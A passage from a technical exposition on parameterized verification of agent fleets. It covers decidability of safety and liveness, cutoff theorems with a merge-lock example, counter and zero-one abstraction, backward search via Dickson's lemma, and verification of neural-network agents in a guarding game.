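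Jaber and colleagues allow such rules in the form of guards, which permit a step only if every copy is in a given set of states. The step that chooses which smoke detectors report the fire has such a guard, so one additional detector in its initial state would block it. This never happens in an actual run, because the earlier broadcast moves every detector out of the initial state. A guard on all copies is therefore sometimes harmless, and Jaber and colleagues give conditions under which safety remains decidable. A guard that requires at least one copy to be in a given state causes no difficulty, since extra copies can't make it false.

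Fairness assumptions also interfere with monotonicity. They require a copy that repeatedly has the chance to act to eventually take it, so the extra copy may no longer be able to stay idle forever. This is one reason liveness is often harder to verify than safety.

### How communication affects decidability and cost

German and Sistla studied pairwise meetings. If all processes are identical, their algorithm takes time polynomial in the size of the template, which is usually practical. If the system also has a control process, one process unlike the others, the time can be double exponential. For a size of 10, a double exponential such as 2 to the power 2¹⁰ has 309 digits. The merge lock is a control process, and an orchestrating agent would be one too, so many AI fleets belong in this slower class. These times are worst cases, and a control process with two states, such as the lock, is far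 from the worst.

With fairness, the problem for systems with a control process stays decidable but is at least as hard as the reachability problem for vector addition systems, which are machines that can raise and lower counters but cannot test them for zero. Balasubramanian, Esparza and Raskin (2020), in *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols Is Easy*, describe the equivalent problem for Petri nets as non-elementary, meaning that the time needed to solve it exceeds any fixed tower of exponentials as inputs grow.

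Safety is decidable for broadcast protocols, but liveness is not. In *On the Verification of Broadcast Protocols*, Esparza, Finkel and Mayr (1999) showed that an earlier procedure for checking safety might never stop, while another always does, although its worst-case complexity is non-elementary. They also proved that no algorithm can determine in every case even whether a broadcast protocol can run forever.

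A weaker kind of broadcast, like the tick of a shared clock, reaches all processes but has no special sender. *Parameterized Model-Checking of Discrete-Timed Networks and Symmetric-Broadcast Systems* (2023) combines such ticks with pairwise meetings. If all processes are identical, both safety and liveness are decidable. Adding a control process makes the system as powerful as one with ordinary broadcast, and liveness becomes undecidable. Fleets that run on a common schedule under an orchestrator have both the shared tick and the control process.

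Verifying liveness for processes that share registers without locks gets easier when the number of processes, n, is left open. Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, report that the problem is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of processes, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. For an arbitrary number, it is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found, which most computer scientists believe to be easier. Horn and Sangnier explain that the search for a violation can add processes as needed.

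Checking safety is no harder than checking liveness in this setting. A checker can modify the system so that a process that reaches a forbidden state can stay there forever, then check whether any run visits that state infinitely often. Liveness is therefore undecidable wherever safety is undecidable.

| How copies communicate | Safety for every n | Liveness for every n | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
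| Pairwise meetings, identical copies | Decidable | Decidable | Polynomial without fairness |
| Pairwise meetings, with a control process | Decidable | Decidable | Up to double exponential; non-elementary with fairness |
| Shared registers without locks | Decidable | Decidable | In NP |
| Pairwise meetings and clock ticks, identical copies | Decidable | Decidable | PSPACE for safety; up to exponential time for liveness |
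| Pairwise meetings and clock ticks, with a control process | Decidable | Undecidable | Non-elementary for safety |
| Broadcast | Decidable | Undecidable | Non-elementary for safety |
| Broadcast, with guards on all copies | Decidable under extra conditions | Undecidable | Depends on the conditions |
| Ring with a two-valued token | Undecidable | Undecidable | No algorithm exists |

Each row applies to properties that suit its method, such as the behaviour of one copy or a forbidden combination of states. A small change in the wording of a property can matter as much as how the copies communicate. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare two questions about identical processes that meet in pairs. Deciding whether the fleet can reach a point where at least one process is in a given local state takes polynomial time, but deciding whether it can reach a point where exactly one process is in that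 state is non-elementary. For a fleet of fixed size, both questions can be answered using at most polynomial memory.

Monotonicity explains the gap. Adding a copy cannot make "at least one" false, but it can turn "exactly one" into "two". Verifying that no copy ever enters the state "approved without review" therefore takes little computation, while verifying that there is never exactly one copy reviewing can take an extremely large amount. Deadlock, where no process can take another step, is also hard to check, because it depends on some states having no copies in them. German and Sistla proved that checking whether any fleet size allows a deadlock is decidable, but again as hard as reachability in vector addition systems.

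## Finding a fleet size that settles all larger ones

For many templates, any failure that can occur in a larger fleet can also occur in a fleet of one particular small size, called a cutoff. Once someone has proved a cutoff correct, an ordinary model checker can establish the guarantee for every larger n by searching a finite model.

### What counts as a cutoff

Kouvaros and Lomuscio define a cutoff for a property as a number c such that the fleet of size c has the property if and only if every fleet of size c or more has it, so a single check at size c is enough. In *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic*, Lotan, Frenkel and Shoham (2024) instead call k a cutoff if checking every size up to k is enough to establish the property for all sizes.

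Their definition fits their cutoff proofs, which show that a failure in any fleet larger than k also occurs in some smaller fleet. Repeating this step leads to a failing fleet of size k or less, but not necessarily exactly k, so every size up to k needs checking.

The voting rule shows how confusing the two definitions can mislead a reader. "No change enters on its author's vote alone" fails in a fleet of one and holds in every larger fleet, so 2 is a cutoff in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's sense. An engineer who checks only a fleet of two gets a correct answer for n ≥ 2 but learns nothing about n = 1, where checking would reveal the failure. In monotone models the difference between the definitions doesn't matter for safety, because a failure at a small size persists when copies are added.

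*Reactive Synthesis* (2018) sets a stricter condition for a cutoff c, requiring every size above c to give the same verdict as c. The earlier fleet that fails at every odd size and is safe at every even one has no cutoff in this sense. In the looser sense, it has a cutoff of 1, because the failure at n = 1 disproves the claim that fleets of every size are safe.

Jaber and colleagues note that a safety property always has a cutoff in the looser sense. If some fleet fails, its size is a cutoff, and if none fails, any size is. But no algorithm can compute a cutoff in general. The useful results are theorems that give a cutoff for a whole class of templates and properties. *Analyzing Guarded Protocols* (2017) points out that with such a cutoff, checking a property for every fleet size is decidable exactly when checking it for a fixed size is.

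### A cutoff of 2 for the merge lock

In the sound merge lock, a copy tests the lock and takes it in one step. This lock has a cutoff of 2 for the property that two copies never merge at once. The proof shows that if two copies could collide in a larger fleet, they could also collide in a fleet of two.

Suppose two copies in a large fleet merge at the same time. We can end the run at the first moment this happens, call the two copies A and B, and delete all the other copies and their steps. The remaining steps, all by A and B, end with both of them merging. If a fleet of two can carry out these steps, it has the same failure as the large fleet.

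Asking for the lock and releasing it are still possible, because each depends only on the copy doing it. Taking the lock is harder to check, because the lock must be free and the deleted copies also took and released it. Suppose A takes the lock at a moment when it was free in the original run but is taken in the shortened one. Then B must have taken it earlier and must still be merging. B's step also left the lock taken in the original run, so some other copy must have released it before A took it. Only a merging copy can release the lock, so that copy and B were merging at the same time. That would be a collision before the first collision, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies when B takes the lock, so every step of the shortened run is possible.

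Conversely, a collision between two copies can also happen in any larger fleet, because the model is monotone. So 2 is a cutoff. The earlier search of the two-copy model found no collision, so the property holds for every n.

A direct proof is just as short for a lock this simple, but the cutoff becomes more useful as the template grows. The argument doesn't depend on what a copy does between merges, so an engineer can add many local states, such as those for budget limits and retries, without changing the cutoff. The new steps must involve only the copy itself, and copies must still enter and leave "merging" only through the lock. The model checker must then search a larger two-copy model, but nobody has to redo the proof.

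Lotan and colleagues use a computer to check arguments of this kind. The user writes one formula that selects an element to delete and another that relates states of the larger system to states of the smaller one. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, then checks whether the smaller system can match every step of the larger one.

One example from Lotan and colleagues is a tree of nodes in which each node terminates once all its children have reported terminating. An orchestrating agent whose sub-agents have their own sub-agents could work this way. The property to check is that every node has terminated once the root has. Lotan and colleagues show that any tree with more than two nodes can lose a node other than the root and still match the original run, so checking trees of one and two nodes is enough to decide whether the property holds for trees of every size.

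The example also shows why it matters that fleets are finite. The formulas are written in first-order logic, which cannot express that a tree has finitely many nodes. They therefore allow infinite structures in which the root has no direct children but has infinitely many nodes below it. The root can then terminate at once, which violates the property. Lotan and colleagues avoid this false alarm by deleting nodes one at a time, which reduces every finite tree to two nodes but cannot do so for an infinite one.

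### Robots that mimic one another

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2013 theorem covers templates in which every action is either a private step by one agent or a joint step by all agents. In these templates, an agent's next state depends only on its current state and its own action, and any agent may do nothing. For properties written in their logic without the "next" operator, the cutoff is the number of variables in the property, so a property of two agents has a cutoff of 2.

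The proof for a property with m variables compares a fleet of n agents with a smaller fleet of m. Because the agents are interchangeable, it is enough to check the property for agents 1 to m. Deleting the other agents from any run of the larger fleet leaves a possible run of the smaller one, because an agent can take a private step without the others, and if all n agents can take a joint step, so can the first m.

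Going from the smaller fleet to the larger one takes more care, because a single agent that isn't ready can block a joint step. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore make every extra agent mimic agent 1. Whenever agent 1 takes a private step, the extra agents take the same step one after another. This puts them in the same local state as agent 1, so they are ready for a joint step whenever agent 1 is. Agents 1 to m stay in their current states while the extra agents copy the step, but this pause doesn't affect whether a formula without "next" is true.

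They applied the theorem to the robots with faulty position sensors. Each robot has its own track with eight positions, and a joint step keeps any robot from moving on before the others have caught up. Two of the properties concern a single robot: it never leaves the goal region after entering, and it never halts before reaching that region. Both have a cutoff of 1, so checking one robot confirms them for every n.

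Two more properties concern pairs of robots, so their cutoff is 2. The check showed that a halted robot knows that every other robot is in the goal region, but does not always know that every other robot has halted too, because the sensors can give different readings.

The extended model checker, MCMAS-P, counts the variables in the property, builds a fleet of that size and checks it. For comparison, Kouvaros and Lomuscio also checked the first of the two pair properties in larger fleets, on a PC with a time limit of one hour:

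| Robots | States | Ordered pairs of robots | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 201 | 2 | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 30 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 870 | 18 seconds |
| 60 | 3.6 × 10⁵⁷ | 3,540 | 868 seconds |
| 90 | Unknown | 8,010 | Over one hour |

Checking two robots determines whether the property holds for every n ≥ 2, while each of the other checks covers only one fleet size.

The class of templates is narrow, though, as the mimicry in the proof shows. If one agent can ever start merging, a second can copy its steps and merge as well, so no template in this class can implement a lock. The theorem therefore does not apply to the merge lock, even though it would also have given a cutoff of 2. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge that their agents cannot react differently to different actions of the environment.

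### How large cutoffs get

Researchers have proved cutoffs for many other models. *A case study on parametric verification of failure detectors* (2021) lists results for rings that pass messages, systems with guards, token-based communication and algorithms that rely on quorums. Emerson and Namjoshi proved some of the best-known cutoffs, for token rings. *Reactive Synthesis* reports these as 2 for properties of a single process and 3 for properties of a process and its neighbour.

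Sometimes the cutoff depends on the template as well as the property. *Parameterized Verification of Disjunctive Timed Networks* (André, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) covers timed automata, which are templates with clocks. The guards in these templates permit a step only if another copy is in a given location (local state). If the guards mention k locations and the property concerns m copies, m + k is a cutoff.

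Suppose an agent may publish only while another copy is on call, and may merge only while another copy is reviewing. These guards mention two locations, so a property of one agent has a cutoff of 3 and a property of two agents has a cutoff of 4. To satisfy the guards, one of the two extra copies goes on call as early as possible and stays there, and the other does the same with reviewing. The theorem therefore requires that a copy may stay in those locations indefinitely. If a reviewer has to leave after an hour, the theorem doesn't apply, and a cutoff may not exist in the strict sense these researchers use. The theorem also doesn't cover deadlocks of the whole fleet, which depend on all copies at once.

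Even m + k copies can be too many to check, because each copy has its own clocks and the search can grow exponentially with the number of clocks. André and colleagues therefore compute the earliest time at which a copy could reach each guard location in a fleet of any size. They then replace the guard with a condition on the time and analyse a single copy. In their small example, a copy could reach a certain location after 2 time units without guards. With guards, another copy has to reach a guard location first, so it takes 6 units in a fleet of two or more, and a lone copy never gets there.

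Jaber and colleagues give conditions that keep cutoffs small in models with broadcasts and guards. Roughly, a copy must be able to reach the relevant states without needing another copy to be in a particular state. If these conditions hold and the property forbids m copies from being in a given state at once, the cutoff is m. For example, if at most two smoke detectors may report a fire, the property forbids three from doing so at once, and the cutoff is 3. A program can check the conditions on the template in polynomial time.

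They tested this on seven applications, including a lock service, a key-value store and a NASA landing protocol for small airports. The cutoffs ranged from 2 to 5, and the checks took 0.12 to 17.1 seconds. With more than nine processes, the checks for every application exceeded the 30-minute limit.

Without such conditions, a small template can have a large cutoff. In an example by Jaber and colleagues, an opening broadcast puts its sender into a cycle of three states and all the other copies into a cycle of five. Each further broadcast comes from a copy in the cycle of five, which then drops out for good, and moves every other copy to the next state of its cycle. A copy can reach the target state only when the first sender is in the third state of its cycle and some copy in the longer cycle is in the fifth. This first happens after 14 of these broadcasts. The opening and closing steps bring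 the total to 16, and each step needs a sender that has not sent before, so reaching the target state takes at least 16 copies.

If the two cycles have p and q states, where p and q share no common factor, the number of copies required becomes pq + 1. Cycles of 100 and 101 states would require 10,101 copies.

In the worst case, the cutoffs for broadcast protocols grow faster than any function that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. These functions include exponentials and towers of exponentials, so no computer could search a fleet as large as the cutoff.

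| Model | Property | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Merge lock | Two copies never merge at once | 2 |
| Private and joint steps only | Concerns m copies | m |
| Token ring | Concerns one process, or two neighbours | 2, or 3 |
| Clocks, with guards on k locations | Concerns m copies | m + k |
| Broadcasts and guards, under Jaber and colleagues' conditions | Never m copies in a given state | m |
| Two cycles of p and q states | No copy reaches the target state | At least pq + 1 |
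| Broadcast protocols in general | No copy reaches a given state | Can be too large for any practical use |

### Whether a cutoff exists when copies meet in pairs

Horn and Sangnier asked whether an algorithm can determine if a cutoff exists for networks in which copies communicate in pairs. Their cutoff is a number B such that every fleet of B or more copies has a run that takes all of them from the initial state to the final state. It is an emergence threshold, because smaller fleets may have no such run. Even in a fleet of B or more copies, other runs may get stuck.

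Suppose two unfinished copies can meet, review each other's work and both finish. A fleet of even size can finish, but a fleet of odd size always has one copy left over, so no fleet size B settles all larger ones. If a finished copy can review the leftover one, every fleet of two or more can finish, and B is 2.

When no copy acts as a leader, B exists if and only if two consecutive fleet sizes, n and n + 1, can both finish. n² is then always large enough to serve as B, because a fleet can split into groups that finish one after another. For example, if groups of 3 and groups of 4 can finish, then so can fleets of 6 (3 + 3), 7 (3 + 4), 8 (4 + 4) and every larger size. A fleet of 5 may not be able to finish, so 6 is large enough in this case, and n² gives the more cautious value of 9.

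Horn and Sangnier proved that the existence of a threshold B is decidable, but that the problem is non-elementary if the fleet has a leader, such as an orchestrating agent. Their method for fleets without a leader could still need an exponential amount of memory. Balasubramanian and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for these leaderless fleets. They also showed that if B exists, it is at most exponential in a polynomial of the protocol's size. An engineer can therefore learn quickly that a leaderless fleet has a threshold, but the threshold may be larger than the number of copies the company can run.

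They also studied a weaker requirement, that the number of copies left unfinished never exceeds some fixed bound. The first version of the review example meets it, because at most one copy is left unfinished however large the fleet is. Without a leader, checking this requirement also takes polynomial time.

### Searching for a cutoff

*CUBA* (2018) notes that a cutoff derived from a general theorem is often too large for practical verification. The alternative is to search for a cutoff for one particular program, which *Parameterized Synthesis* calls a dynamic cutoff. *IJIT* (2017) describes Ecut, a tool that looks for a number of threads large enough to reach every thread state that any number of threads could reach. Kouvaros and Lomuscio discuss another method, which goes through the fleet sizes until it finds a fleet that can simulate a special structure containing the behaviour of all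 fleets, though such a fleet may not exist.

*CUBA* applies the same idea to a different quantity, the number of times a program switches between threads. Almost all of its test programs needed only a small bound, but the method may run forever on others.

A search of this kind has to prove that no larger fleet reaches any new state, because several sizes in a row can add nothing before a larger one does. In the example with two cycles, fleets of 6 to 15 copies all reach every state except the target, and a fleet of 16 reaches the target too.

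### How cutoffs go wrong

Proving a cutoff of 10 requires an argument that any failure among 11 or more copies implies a failure among 10 or fewer, like the deletion argument for the merge lock. A verification report that only lists passing checks for fleets of 1 to 10 copies does not prove the cutoff, because the template with two cycles would also pass those checks, and it fails at 16 copies.

People can also get a wrong result by applying a proved cutoff to a system outside the class it was proved for. Suppose a waiting copy in the merge-lock model may enter a new state, "overriding", whenever the lock is taken. The property "no copy ever overrides" has one variable, so Kouvaros and Lomuscio's rule would give a cutoff of 1. With one copy, the lock is never taken while that copy waits, so the check passes. With two copies, one can merge while the other overrides, so the property fails.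 The rule doesn't apply because taking the lock is neither a private step nor a joint step of all copies.

Checking one or two sizes above the supposed cutoff will often reveal that the cutoff is wrong, because the verdict changes. If the verdict stays the same, the engineer still has to compare the template with the theorem's conditions, because small differences matter. For example, the token-ring cutoffs cannot extend to a ring whose token takes two values, because verification is undecidable for such rings.

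A cutoff can also fail to cover the property being checked. Außerlechner, Jacobs and Khalimov (2015), in *Tight Cutoffs for Guarded Protocols with Fairness*, found that earlier cutoffs for guarded systems were of limited use for liveness, because the proofs behind them turned fair runs into unfair ones. Those cutoffs also assumed systems without outside input, whereas AI agents constantly receive new tasks and files. Außerlechner and colleagues proved new cutoffs that allow for both fairness and outside input.

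A correct cutoff can also become wrong if the system changes after the proof. Suppose an engineer adds a counter of waiting copies to the merge-lock model and lets a copy merge without the lock whenever ten copies are waiting. The two-copy check still passes, because the counter never reaches ten. In a fleet of ten, all the copies can wait at once. One can then merge without the lock, and another can take the free lock and merge too. The deletion argument no longer works, because deleting the other eight copies also lowers the counter.

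Shared counters can make verification much harder. According to *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters*, checking whether some fleet can bring a copy into a given state takes polynomial time if all counters start at 0 and copies cannot test whether a counter is 0. If one counter starts at 1, as the merge lock does, the problem becomes much harder in the worst case. If copies can test several counters for 0, it becomes undecidable.

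After changing the template, the engineer has to go through the proof again, because repeating the old check at the old cutoff won't reveal whether the change has invalidated the proof. If it has, the proof will break at the step the change affects. A proof in the style of Lotan and colleagues makes this easier, because the engineer can rerun Z3 on the changed model. The check fails if the smaller fleet can no longer match a step of the larger one.

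## Counting copies instead of tracking each one

A cutoff proof requires someone to find an argument that fits the template. For many models, an algorithm can instead cover every fleet size in a single search. It tracks how many copies are in each local state, but not which ones. Researchers call this counter abstraction.

### From names to numbers

In the merge-lock model, each copy is working, waiting or merging, and the lock is free or taken. Ten copies therefore have 2 × 3¹⁰ = 118,098 possible states. If we record only how many copies are working, waiting and merging, there are 66 possible combinations of counts, or 132 states once we include the lock. The number of states the fleet can reach drops from 6,144 to 21. For 30,000 copies, it drops from a number with more than 9,000 digits to 60,001.

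A state now has the form (lock; working, waiting, merging), and a fleet of ten starts in (free;10,0,0). Each action adds and subtracts:

| Action | Lock before | Lock after | Change in the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ask | either | unchanged | working −1, waiting +1 |
| take | free | taken | waiting −1, merging +1 |
| release | taken | free | merging −1, working +1 |

Eichler, Jacobs and Weil-Kennedy call a model of this kind a counter system in *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction* (2024). It has one controller, here the lock, and any number of identical users. No step changes the number of users.

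The counts are enough to check that two copies never merge at once, because that property depends only on how many copies are merging. But they don't show what happens to a particular copy during a run. If (free;9,1,0) occurs twice, the waiting copy may be the same one both times or a different one, so the counts alone don't show whether every waiting copy eventually merges.

### Searching backwards from a collision

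With counting, each fleet size takes less computation to check, but there are still infinitely many sizes. Backward search checks all of them at once. It starts from the collisions and works out which states could lead to one.

One state covers another if the lock is the same in both and the first has at least as many copies in every local state. For example, (free;5,0,2) covers (free;0,0,2). Every state with two or more merging copies covers either (free;0,0,2) or (taken;0,0,2), so these two minimal states describe every collision in every fleet.

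The description stays this compact as the search works backward. In a monotone model, extra copies never block a step, so if one state can reach a collision, every state that covers it can too. *Monotonic Abstraction Techniques* (2014) explains that the set of predecessors therefore also consists of all states that cover certain minimal states, so the search only has to store the minimal ones.

To undo an action, the search computes the smallest state from which the action leads to a given state or to one that covers it. For the merge lock, the whole computation fits in a table:

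| Start from | Undo | Smallest state before | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (free;0,0,2) or (taken;0,0,2) | ask | (same lock;1,0,2) | No, covers the state it came from |
| (taken;0,0,2) | take | (free;0,1,1) | Yes |
| (free;0,0,2) | release | (taken;0,0,3) | No, covers (taken;0,0,2) |
| (free;0,1,1) | ask | (free;1,0,1) | Yes |
| (free;0,1,1) | release | (taken;0,1,2) | No, covers (taken;0,0,2) |
| (free;1,0,1) | ask | (free;2,0,1) | No, covers (free;1,0,1) |
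| (free;1,0,1) | release | (taken;0,0,2) | No, already known |

The missing combinations are impossible. For instance, "take" never leaves the lock free.

The search stops with four minimal states: (free;0,0,2), (taken;0,0,2), (free;0,1,1) and (free;1,0,1). Each has at least one merging copy. A fleet of n copies starts in (free;n,0,0), where no copy is merging, so no starting state covers any of the four. Therefore no fleet of any size can reach a collision. Unlike the cutoff proof, this proof required no insight into why the lock works.

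The faulty lock, in which checking and taking are separate steps, has a fourth local state, "cleared". Its states have the form (lock; working, waiting, cleared, merging). One path back from a collision at (taken;0,0,0,2) goes as follows:

1. Undoing "take" gives (taken;0,0,1,1), since a cleared copy takes the lock whether or not it is free.
2. Undoing "take" again gives (free;0,0,2,0).
3. Undoing "check" gives (free;0,1,1,0).
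4. Undoing "check" again gives (free;0,2,0,0).
5. Undoing "ask" gives (free;1,1,0,0).
6. Undoing "ask" again gives (free;2,0,0,0).

The last state is the starting state of a fleet of two. In reverse, the path is the six-step collision described earlier, which gives the engineer a concrete failure to examine. The starting state of every larger fleet covers (free;2,0,0,0), so all of them fail too. If the search continues to the end, it finds 17 minimal states, each with exactly two copies, so a single copy is safe.

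### Why the search ends

Dickson's lemma, a result about whole numbers, guarantees that the search eventually stops finding new minimal states. As Figueira, Figueira and colleagues (2010) state it in *Ackermannian and Primitive-Recursive Bounds with Dickson's Lemma*, every infinite sequence of k-tuples of natural numbers contains a tuple that is at least as large in every position as an earlier one.

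Their proof idea is easy to follow for pairs. Suppose a sequence starts with (2,2) and no later pair is at least as large as an earlier one in both positions. Every later pair must then contain a 0 or a 1, so it belongs to at least one of four groups: first number 0, first number 1, second number 0 or second number 1. The pairs in one group differ only in their other number, which has to fall every time, as in (0,100), (0,99). It can't fall below 0, so each group is finite and so is the sequence. For triples, fixing one number leaves pairs, and the same argument applies.

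Backward search adds a state only if it does not cover an earlier one. *Reachability and Related Problems in Vector Addition Systems with Nested Zero Tests* (2025) points out that, by Dickson's lemma, the sequence of added states must therefore be finite. The argument still holds with the lock, because states with a free lock and states with a taken lock form two sequences, and both must be finite.

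The argument works only if counts cannot go below zero. *Well Behaved Transition Systems* (2016) gives an example with pairs of numbers that may be negative. Pairs are compared by their first numbers, then by their second if the first are equal. The only step adds 1 to the second number. To check whether (0,0) can reach (1,1) or any larger pair, a backward search goes through (1,0), (1,−1), (1,−2) and so on without end, although the answer is no because the first number never changes.

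The same reasoning covers many models besides locks. According to *Parameterized Verification of Coverability in Well-Structured Broadcast Networks* (2018), the method needs monotonicity, an ordering of states with the property in Dickson's lemma, a way to compare states in that ordering, and a way to compute the minimal predecessors. An algorithm can then always decide whether the system can reach a state that covers a given one. A standard reference for the method is "General decidability theorems for infinite-state systems" (Abdulla, Cerans, Jonsson and Tsay, 1996), which *Keeping a Crowd Safe* cites.

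The search is guaranteed to end, but not to end soon. Figueira and colleagues give the sequence (0,1), (L,0), (L−1,0), …, (1,0), which satisfies the condition and can be arbitrarily long, because L can be any number. In a real model, undoing a step changes the counts by limited amounts, which rules out jumps like the one from (0,1) to (L,0) and makes a bound possible. But the bound that Figueira and colleagues give rises steeply with k, the number of counts. If k is not fixed in advance, the bound grows too fast to be computed by any program whose loops all have preset lengths, as do the worst cutoffs for broadcast protocols.

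The worst case is better for models such as the merge lock, in which each step adds and subtracts fixed amounts. According to *On the Length of Strongly Monotone Descending Chains over ℕᵈ* (2023), the number of rounds is at most doubly exponential in d, the number of counters, and polynomial in the rest of the description if d is fixed. The merge lock has three counters, and its search needed three rounds, the last of which added nothing. Adding a yes-or-no fact such as "over budget" to the template can double d, but adding running copies does not change d.

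Counting copies also allows shortcuts that would make no sense if each copy were tracked separately. For copies that meet in pairs and have no leader, Balasubramanian and colleagues let a step move a fraction of a copy, such as a third. They treat these fleets as a special class of Petri nets, a model in which steps can also change the total count. For Petri nets in general, deciding whether one state can lead to another takes polynomial time with fractions but is non-elementary without them. If a fractional run exists, multiplying the whole fleet by a large enough number turns every fraction into whole copies. They combine this with a second result about adjusting the counts to get their fast test for whether an emergence threshold exists.

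### Recording only which states have copies in them

Zero-one abstraction keeps even less information. It records whether each local state contains at least one copy, but not how many. Three local states give seven possible combinations, since at least one state must contain a copy. The lock has two possible values, so the full model has 14 states, whether the fleet has ten copies or ten million.

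This is too coarse to verify the sound merge lock. Suppose the lock is taken and "merging" contains at least one copy. When a copy releases the lock, the record doesn't show whether it was the only one merging, so the abstract model must allow for others. The abstract model can therefore reach a state in which the lock is free while some copy is still merging. This state never occurs in the real model, but in the abstract model it leads directly to a collision.

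An older variant distinguishes only between no copies, one copy and many copies. It would handle this case because the number of merging copies only alternates between zero and one. But it is also approximate, as Eichler and colleagues note, and can raise false alarms in other cases.

Eichler and colleagues identify the models for which zero-one abstraction loses no precision. These include models with guards that require at least one copy in a given state, broadcasts that any receiver may miss, steps that all copies take together, or shared variables that copies read and write in separate steps. In all of these models, if one copy can go from state p to state q, other copies in p can follow it. Pairwise meetings, reliable broadcasts and working locks lack this property.

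The faulty merge lock belongs to the class because its copies check the lock in one step and write to it in another. In the abstract model, a copy can be in the "merging" state, so by the theorem of Eichler and colleagues, any number of copies can be merging at once in a large enough fleet. In this class, a rule that at most five copies may do something can hold for every n only if no copy can ever do it. Questions such as "can at least five copies be in this state?" have exact answers, but the method does not support upper limits other than zero.

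Within these limits, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory. Eichler and colleagues also allow a step that all copies take together, provided every copy is in a permitted state. They call this result surprising because, when copies move individually, mixing guards of this kind with guards that need only one copy to be in a permitted state makes the problem undecidable.

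### A stand-in for all the other copies

Neither abstraction can follow a particular copy, and neither includes a neural network. Kouvaros and colleagues' 2024 study of agents that perceive through a neural network presents an abstract model that does both. For a property with m variables, the model contains m ordinary copies, the environment, and a "zero-one agent" that represents all the other copies. Its state is the set of local states that at least one of those other copies could be in.

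The small colony described earlier shows how it moves. Its copies start with a health of 2, lose 1 by guarding, and gain 1 by resting if somebody guards or lose 2 if nobody does. With one tracked copy, the zero-one agent starts as {2} and has several possible next states:

| The other copies | Tracked copy guards | Tracked copy rests |
|---|---|---|
| All guard | {1} | {1} |
| Some guard, some rest | {1, 3} | {1, 3} |
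| All rest | {3} | {0} |

The set {1, 3} represents one copy at health 1 and 999 at health 3, or any other split with at least one copy at each value. The checker then applies the network to each health value in the set to find which actions copies at that level can take.

The method relies on three theorems about simulation. Here, one model simulates another if it can reproduce everything the other does that matters to the property about the tracked copies.

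1. The abstract model simulates every fleet of m + 1 or more copies, for any number of steps.
2. For any fixed number of steps, some fleet is large enough to simulate the abstract model.
3. A larger fleet simulates every smaller one.

The second theorem requires a fixed number of steps because the groups can keep splitting. A fleet can follow the split from {2} to {1, 3} by sending at least one copy each way, but later splits may need more copies. A large enough fleet can cover any given number of splits, but a finite fleet might not cover an endless series.

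The third theorem holds because copies see only which actions occurred in a round. If an extra copy imitates an existing one, the set of actions stays the same, so nothing else in the system behaves differently.

A universal property, such as "in every run, these two copies are alive after three steps", concerns every possible run. Kouvaros and colleagues settle it with two ordinary checks, one on the abstract model and one on a fleet of m copies. If both succeed, the property holds for every fleet of m or more copies. If the abstract model violates the property, the second theorem shows that some real fleet does too, and the third shows that every larger fleet also does, so no emergence threshold exists.

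The theorems make the second check redundant if the first succeeds. A fleet of m + 1 copies can reproduce every run of a fleet of m, so if the larger fleet has no bad run, neither does the smaller one. For the same reason, a universal property that fails at one fleet size in these models also fails at every larger size. Adding copies can also introduce new bad runs, so a property that holds for a small fleet may fail for a larger one.

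Emergence thresholds therefore matter only for existential properties, which hold when a suitable run exists. These can start to hold at some fleet size and then hold for all larger ones. To find the threshold, Kouvaros and colleagues look for the smallest fleet that simulates the abstract model for the required number of steps, and check the property at each size up to that one.

### The guarding game

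Kouvaros and colleagues tried the method on a harsher version of the colony. Health runs from 0 to 4 and starts at 3. Guarding lowers a copy's health by 2, and resting restores 1 if somebody guards. If nobody guards, everyone loses 3. A copy dies permanently when its health reaches 0.

They trained the network by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in games with four agents. All four used the same network, so each agent learned to play against copies of itself. The network takes the agent's health as its only input and has two hidden layers of four ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The network's two outputs estimate the value of resting and of guarding.

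The existential property was that two given copies can both be alive after k steps. Kouvaros and colleagues checked it on a standard PC with a limit of one hour per check:

| Copies | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes, 0.09 s | No, 1.46 s | No, 5.49 s | No, 61.47 s |
| 3 | Yes, 0.13 s | Yes, 0.30 s | Yes, 0.52 s | Yes, 133.28 s |
| 4 | Yes, 0.53 s | Yes, 1.19 s | Yes, 2.31 s | Yes, 4.28 s |
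| 5 | Yes, 1.15 s | Yes, 3.41 s | Yes, 17.74 s | Yes, 95.83 s |
| 6 | Yes, 5.09 s | Yes, 17.58 s | Timeout | Timeout |

Two copies are enough for two steps, and the threshold is three copies for three, four and five steps. A fleet of three is large enough to simulate the abstract model in this game, so the results for two and three copies determine the result for every larger fleet, including the two cases that timed out. The run times don't rise smoothly, but the timeouts at only six copies suggest that checking a fleet of a hundred directly would be impractical.

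The threshold of 3 also follows from the rules of the game. In a round with one guard, the guard loses 2 and each of the others gains at most 1, so the total health of n copies changes by at most n − 3. Two copies therefore lose total health every round. After each has guarded once, both have a health of 2, and whichever guards next dies. Three copies can survive by taking turns. Their health goes from (3,3,3) to (1,4,4), (2,2,4), (3,3,2), (1,4,3) and back to (2,2,4), and the last three states can repeat forever. This only requires the network to volunteer at health 3 and 4. The method confirmed survival for at most five steps, whereas this calculation covers any number of steps.

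An operator using such a threshold would have to be careful about which copies to count, because it applies to copies that are alive at the start. If one of three dies, the remaining two can't keep the colony going, even though the operator started enough of them.

It is also a threshold for whether survival is possible. The universal property, that a given two or three copies survive in every run, fails after one step at every colony size. Even when the network's output allows an agent to guard, the agent can still rest, so in some run all copies rest in the first round and die together. This may be extremely unlikely in a colony of a thousand, but the model contains no probabilities. Methods that attach probabilities to the counts address how likely such a run is.

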